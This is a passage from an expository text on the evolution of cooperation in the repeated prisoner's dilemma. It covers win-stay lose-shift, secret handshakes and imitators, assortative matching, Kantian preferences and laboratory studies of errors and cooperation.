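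A different remedy is a strategy that exploits unconditional cooperators. A win-stay, lose-shift player repeats her last move if it earned her 3 or 2 and changes it if it earned her 0 or −1. She cooperates in the first round and then whenever both players made the same move in the previous round. Nowak and Sigmund found in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993) that the strategy did unexpectedly well in evolutionary simulations with mutation and selection.

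Two such players recover from a mistake in two rounds. If Ann defects by accident, she earns 3 and defects again, while Bob earns −1 and shifts to defection. Both then earn 0 and shift back to cooperation. The accident lowers their joint payoff by 2 in the first round and by 4 in the second. With a 1% error rate, each player averages 1.94 per round.

Win-stay, lose-shift punishes a defection for only one round, so future payoffs must count for more than they do under tit for tat. A player who defects once gains 1 immediately and loses 2 in the next round, which deters her if 2δ is at least 1, or δ is at least 1/2. The same threshold applies to a constant defector, who earns 3 and 0 in alternate rounds, for a total of 3/(1 − δ²), compared with 2/(1 − δ) for cooperating. When δ is between 1/3 and 1/2, tit for tat can sustain cooperation without errors, but win-stay, lose-shift can't.

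García and van Veelen note that unconditional defectors can invade win-stay, lose-shift, but this depends on the payoffs. With T, R, P and S at 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who defects once gains 2 and loses 2δ, so defection does better for every δ below 1. With the running payoffs, constant defection averages only 1.5 per round in long games, and the cooperators still earn more.

Unconditional cooperators also do poorly here. A win-stay, lose-shift player who defects against one by mistake earns 3, so she keeps defecting until another mistake occurs. In a long game with rare errors, she defects in about half the rounds, and the unconditional cooperator averages only about 0.5. Unconditional cooperators therefore can't spread and open the way for defectors, as they can among tit-for-tat players.

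Boyd's *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that if mistakes are always possible, a strategy can be evolutionarily stable provided it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Mistakes ensure that every sequence sometimes occurs, so a variant that departs from the best response after any of them does worse. With 1% errors, win-stay, lose-shift meets this condition if δ is above about 0.52. Tit for tat does not, because retaliating against another tit-for-tat player is worse than ignoring an accidental defection. Constant defection also meets the condition, so errors can stabilize defection as well as cooperation.

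Win-stay, lose-shift is also poor at getting cooperation started. It alternates between being exploited and defecting when it meets a constant defector, and at δ = 0.9 it needs 5/9 of the population to outgrow defectors, ten times the share that tit for tat needs. A stricter strategy may therefore have to come first. In long games with errors, win-stay, lose-shift and tit for tat both average a payoff of 1 against tit-for-tat players, but two win-stay, lose-shift players earn much more against each other. Win-stay, lose-shift can therefore spread in a tit-for-tat population that has already driven out the defectors.

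Their advantage depends on both players moving at once. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* reports that when players take turns and sometimes make errors, cooperative strategies that remember only the previous round can be Nash equilibria, but only if they are partly random. After mutual defection, they must cooperate with a carefully chosen probability. None of these strategies is evolutionarily stable.

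### Secret handshakes and imitators

Cooperators would lose nothing to defectors if they could recognize each other. In *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990), the economist Arthur Robson proposed a newcomer that recognizes its own kind by a costless signal, the "secret handshake". Against anyone who doesn't signal, it plays as the residents do and gets the same payoff. When two newcomers meet, they switch to actions that give them a higher payoff. Robson shows that such a newcomer can displace any evolutionarily stable strategy that has a lower payoff than another evolutionarily stable strategy.

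In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, the handshake lets cooperators grow from any starting share, but the cooperation is not evolutionarily stable because a player who signals and then defects does even better. Let r be the share of recognizers, who cooperate only with signallers, and m the share of imitators, who signal and always defect. The rest are constant defectors, who don't signal. With the running payoffs, recognizers average 2r − m, imitators 3r and constant defectors 0.

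| Recognizers | Imitators | Defectors | Recognizers' payoff | Imitators' payoff | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1% | 90% | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| 60% | 20% | 20% | 1.00 | 1.80 | 0.96 |
| 20% | 75% | 5% | −0.35 | 0.60 | 0.38 |

Imitators always earn r + m more than recognizers. At first both groups grow as the defectors decline, and the average payoff rises. By the last row, recognizers earn less than defectors, because defectors never cooperate with imitators. Once the recognizers are gone, everybody earns 0. If signalling lowers a player's payoff at all, players who don't signal then outcompete the imitators.

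The population is then back where it began, and new recognizers can arrive with a different signal. Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999) study this cycle with costly signals in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*. They find that cooperation occurs half the time on average as mutation becomes extremely rare, though in the abstract of the 2001 published version they state only that it occurs a positive fraction of the time. In their simulations with more frequent mutation, cooperation could last a long time. It generally did better when mutual cooperation had a much higher payoff than mutual defection and players gained little by exploiting a cooperator. In some cases, though, a larger reward for exploitation led to more cooperation.

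Repetition protects the handshake from imitators, who signal and then defect. Suppose recognizers play tit for tat with anyone who signals and defect against everyone else. At δ = 0.9, an imitator earns 3 from a recognizer only once, while two recognizers earn 20 each from playing each other. Recognizers then outgrow imitators as long as they make up more than 1/18 of those who signal, and they outgrow defectors who don't signal however few recognizers there are. Programs that read each other's code don't need repetition, because a program can't pass FairBot's test while defecting against it.

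### Like meeting like

Cooperators don't need to recognize each other if they meet often enough for other reasons. They may live near each other, or children may inherit their parents' behavior and deal mostly with relatives. Suppose each player meets someone of her own type with probability σ and otherwise meets a random member of the population. Biologists and economists call σ the index of assortativity.

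If a share x of players cooperates in a single round, a cooperator meets another cooperator with probability σ + (1 − σ)x, and a defector meets one with probability (1 − σ)x. Cooperators therefore earn 3σ + 3(1 − σ)x − 1 and defectors earn 3(1 − σ)x. The difference is 3σ − 1, so cooperators do better if σ is above 1/3, whatever their share. Similarity has the same threshold, but it is one player's belief, while σ describes who meets whom, so players benefit from σ just as much if they have never heard of superrationality.

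Much weaker assortment is enough when games repeat. At δ = 0.9, a few tit-for-tat players in a large population of defectors do better than the defectors if σ is above 1/21. Above that threshold, the invasion barrier of 1/18 disappears, and tit for tat can grow from any starting share. Similar players abandon constant defection at the same threshold when they choose a policy for ten rounds.

### Partly Kantian players

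Assortment could also favor certain motives. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, let players choose rationally according to their preferences, while natural selection acts on the preferences through the payoffs they bring. One possible preference mixes selfishness with a form of Kantian morality, which asks what would be right if everyone else did likewise. If the other player uses x, a player with degree of morality κ values using y at

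(1 − κ)V(y, x) + κV(y, y).

A player whose degree of morality, κ, is 0 cares only about her own payoff, while one with κ = 1 chooses as a superrational player would. Alger and Weibull find that selection favors a κ equal to the index of assortativity, σ.

Her valuation has the same formula as in similarity equilibrium, with κ in place of s, so with the running payoffs she cooperates if κ is above 1/3. A population with κ = σ thus cooperates exactly when cooperation would spread under assortment. Someone who believes the other player would follow her with probability s acts just like someone who doesn't believe this but gives morality the weight s. Selection could therefore produce partly superrational behavior in players who fully accept the causal objection.

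In the prisoner's dilemma, κ affects behavior only through whether it is above or below 1/3. Its exact value matters more when cooperation comes in degrees. Suppose a player can give an amount a, which raises the other player's payoff by 3a and lowers her own by a²/2. A player with morality κ gives 3κ, and a selfish player gives nothing. At σ = 0.1, a rare newcomer with κ = 0.1 gives 0.3 and meets her own kind a tenth of the time. She averages 0.09 − 0.045 = 0.045, while the selfish residents get 0. A newcomer with κ = 0.3 gives 0.9 and loses 0.135 on average. Moderate morality can therefore spread where a stronger kind would die out. Alger and Weibull (2015), in *Evolution leads to Kantian morality*, extend the analysis to larger groups and conclude that selfishness is unstable under any assortment.

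These results assume that players' preferences are private. Under random matching (σ = 0), a moral player whose preferences are hidden cooperates with everyone, earns 1 less per match than a selfish player and disappears. If preferences were visible, moral players could cooperate only with each other. They would then be recognizers with a signal that nobody can imitate. They would earn 2 from each other and lose nothing to selfish players, so they could spread even under random matching.

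In Alger and Weibull's model, selection changes what players want, but each player still takes the other's choice as given. In *Evolutionary Stability of Kantian Optimization*, Curry and Roemer consider selection on how players choose. A Nash player picks her best reply to the others' choices, while a Kantian player optimizes interdependently with them. Curry and Roemer ask whether Kantian players would drive out Nash players.

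In the running example, if Kantian players cooperate with everyone and matching is random, Nash players earn 1 more per match and take over. If the index of assortativity is above 1/3, the Kantian players take over instead. They can also succeed under random matching if they can identify each other and defect against everyone else. Treating Kantian choice as a method instead of a preference doesn't change these payoffs, since selection depends only on what players do.

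### Mistakes in the laboratory

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022), in *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, treat a strategy as an automaton and distinguish two kinds of mistake that people make. In an action error, a player makes the wrong move for the state she is in. In a transition error, she loses track of what has happened and goes to the wrong state. For example, she might forget that she was supposed to be retaliating.

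Their experiment in Heidelberg had 214 subjects, who took a reasoning test on the first day. On a later day, they played a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas with changing partners and a continuation probability of 0.75. In some sessions, subjects played only with others from the same half of the test scores, and in the rest, both halves played together. The researchers told nobody how they had formed the groups.

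Subjects with high and low scores cooperated about equally often at first, but the high-scoring groups learned quickly and approached full cooperation. Over roughly the first 20 games, cooperation in the low-scoring groups was about 22% lower than in the mixed groups. When high and low scorers played together, the low scorers did better than they did among themselves. The high scorers did worse and became less likely to resume cooperation after a partner defected.

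Proto and colleagues rank strategies by harshness, from constant defection through the trigger strategy and tit for tat to unconditional cooperation. Their evolutionary and learning models predict that players will use harsher strategies in groups that make more errors, and their experimental estimates fit this prediction. One reason is that errors disrupt cooperation between tit-for-tat players, whereas constant defectors don't cooperate anyway. In the running example, at δ = 0.9, the population share that tit for tat needs to outgrow constant defection rises from 5.6% without errors to about 19% with errors in 10% of moves, and to 43% with errors in 20%.

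In other experiments, by contrast, subjects become more lenient when players misread each other's moves or when the experimenter changes moves at random. Proto and colleagues suggest that players may see less point in punishing an error their partner couldn't have avoided, because punishment won't make the partner more careful. Whether people show the generosity that the theory recommends for accidents may therefore depend on whether they regard the errors as accidents.

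Moghaddasi Kelishomi, Sgroi and Sofianos (2026), in *Rationality and Cooperation*, grouped subjects by how consistently they made 25 choices about dividing points between two risky accounts. The most consistent quarter cooperated and earned considerably more in the repeated game than the rest. They also made fewer action errors, whereas intelligence seemed to help mainly by reducing transition errors. The payoffs were T = 50, R = 48, P = 25 and S = 12, so a trigger strategy could sustain cooperation at any δ above 0.08. Exploiting a partner gained a player only 2 points, so temptation is an unlikely explanation for failures to cooperate. But the researchers did not assign consistency at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

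Mistakes are hard to identify when people play each other, because an apparent error may be a sensible response to doubts about the partner. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, removed those doubts by having each subject play against a computer. The subjects knew that the computer used the trigger strategy and what that meant. With payoffs of 120, 75, 30 and 15, they should have cooperated in every round if δ was above 1/2 and defected in every round if it was below.

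Only 1% to 3% of subjects did this throughout, depending on the sample. First-round cooperation depended strongly on δ. Among university students in the main version, it rose from 10% at δ = 0.1 to 76% at δ = 0.7. But 40% to 54% of subjects cooperated at least once after defecting, when the computer was certain to defect for the rest of the game. This could only lower their payoff, and it became rarer with experience but never disappeared.

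Many subjects also began by cooperating and then defected in a round they guessed would be the last. Duffy and colleagues call this "end-timing", and it became more common with experience. The chance of another round was always the same, so subjects had no way to tell which round would be last. At δ = 0.7, defecting after a run of cooperation earns an average of 190 points from that round on, while continuing to cooperate earns 250.

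In an earlier paper, Proto and others counted defection straight after mutual cooperation as a failure to carry out a strategy. Duffy and colleagues point out that it may be a deliberate gamble on the game ending, which makes some earlier findings about errors less certain. The choice of remedy depends on which it is, because forgiveness restores cooperation after an accidental defection but gives players who expect it more reason to gamble.
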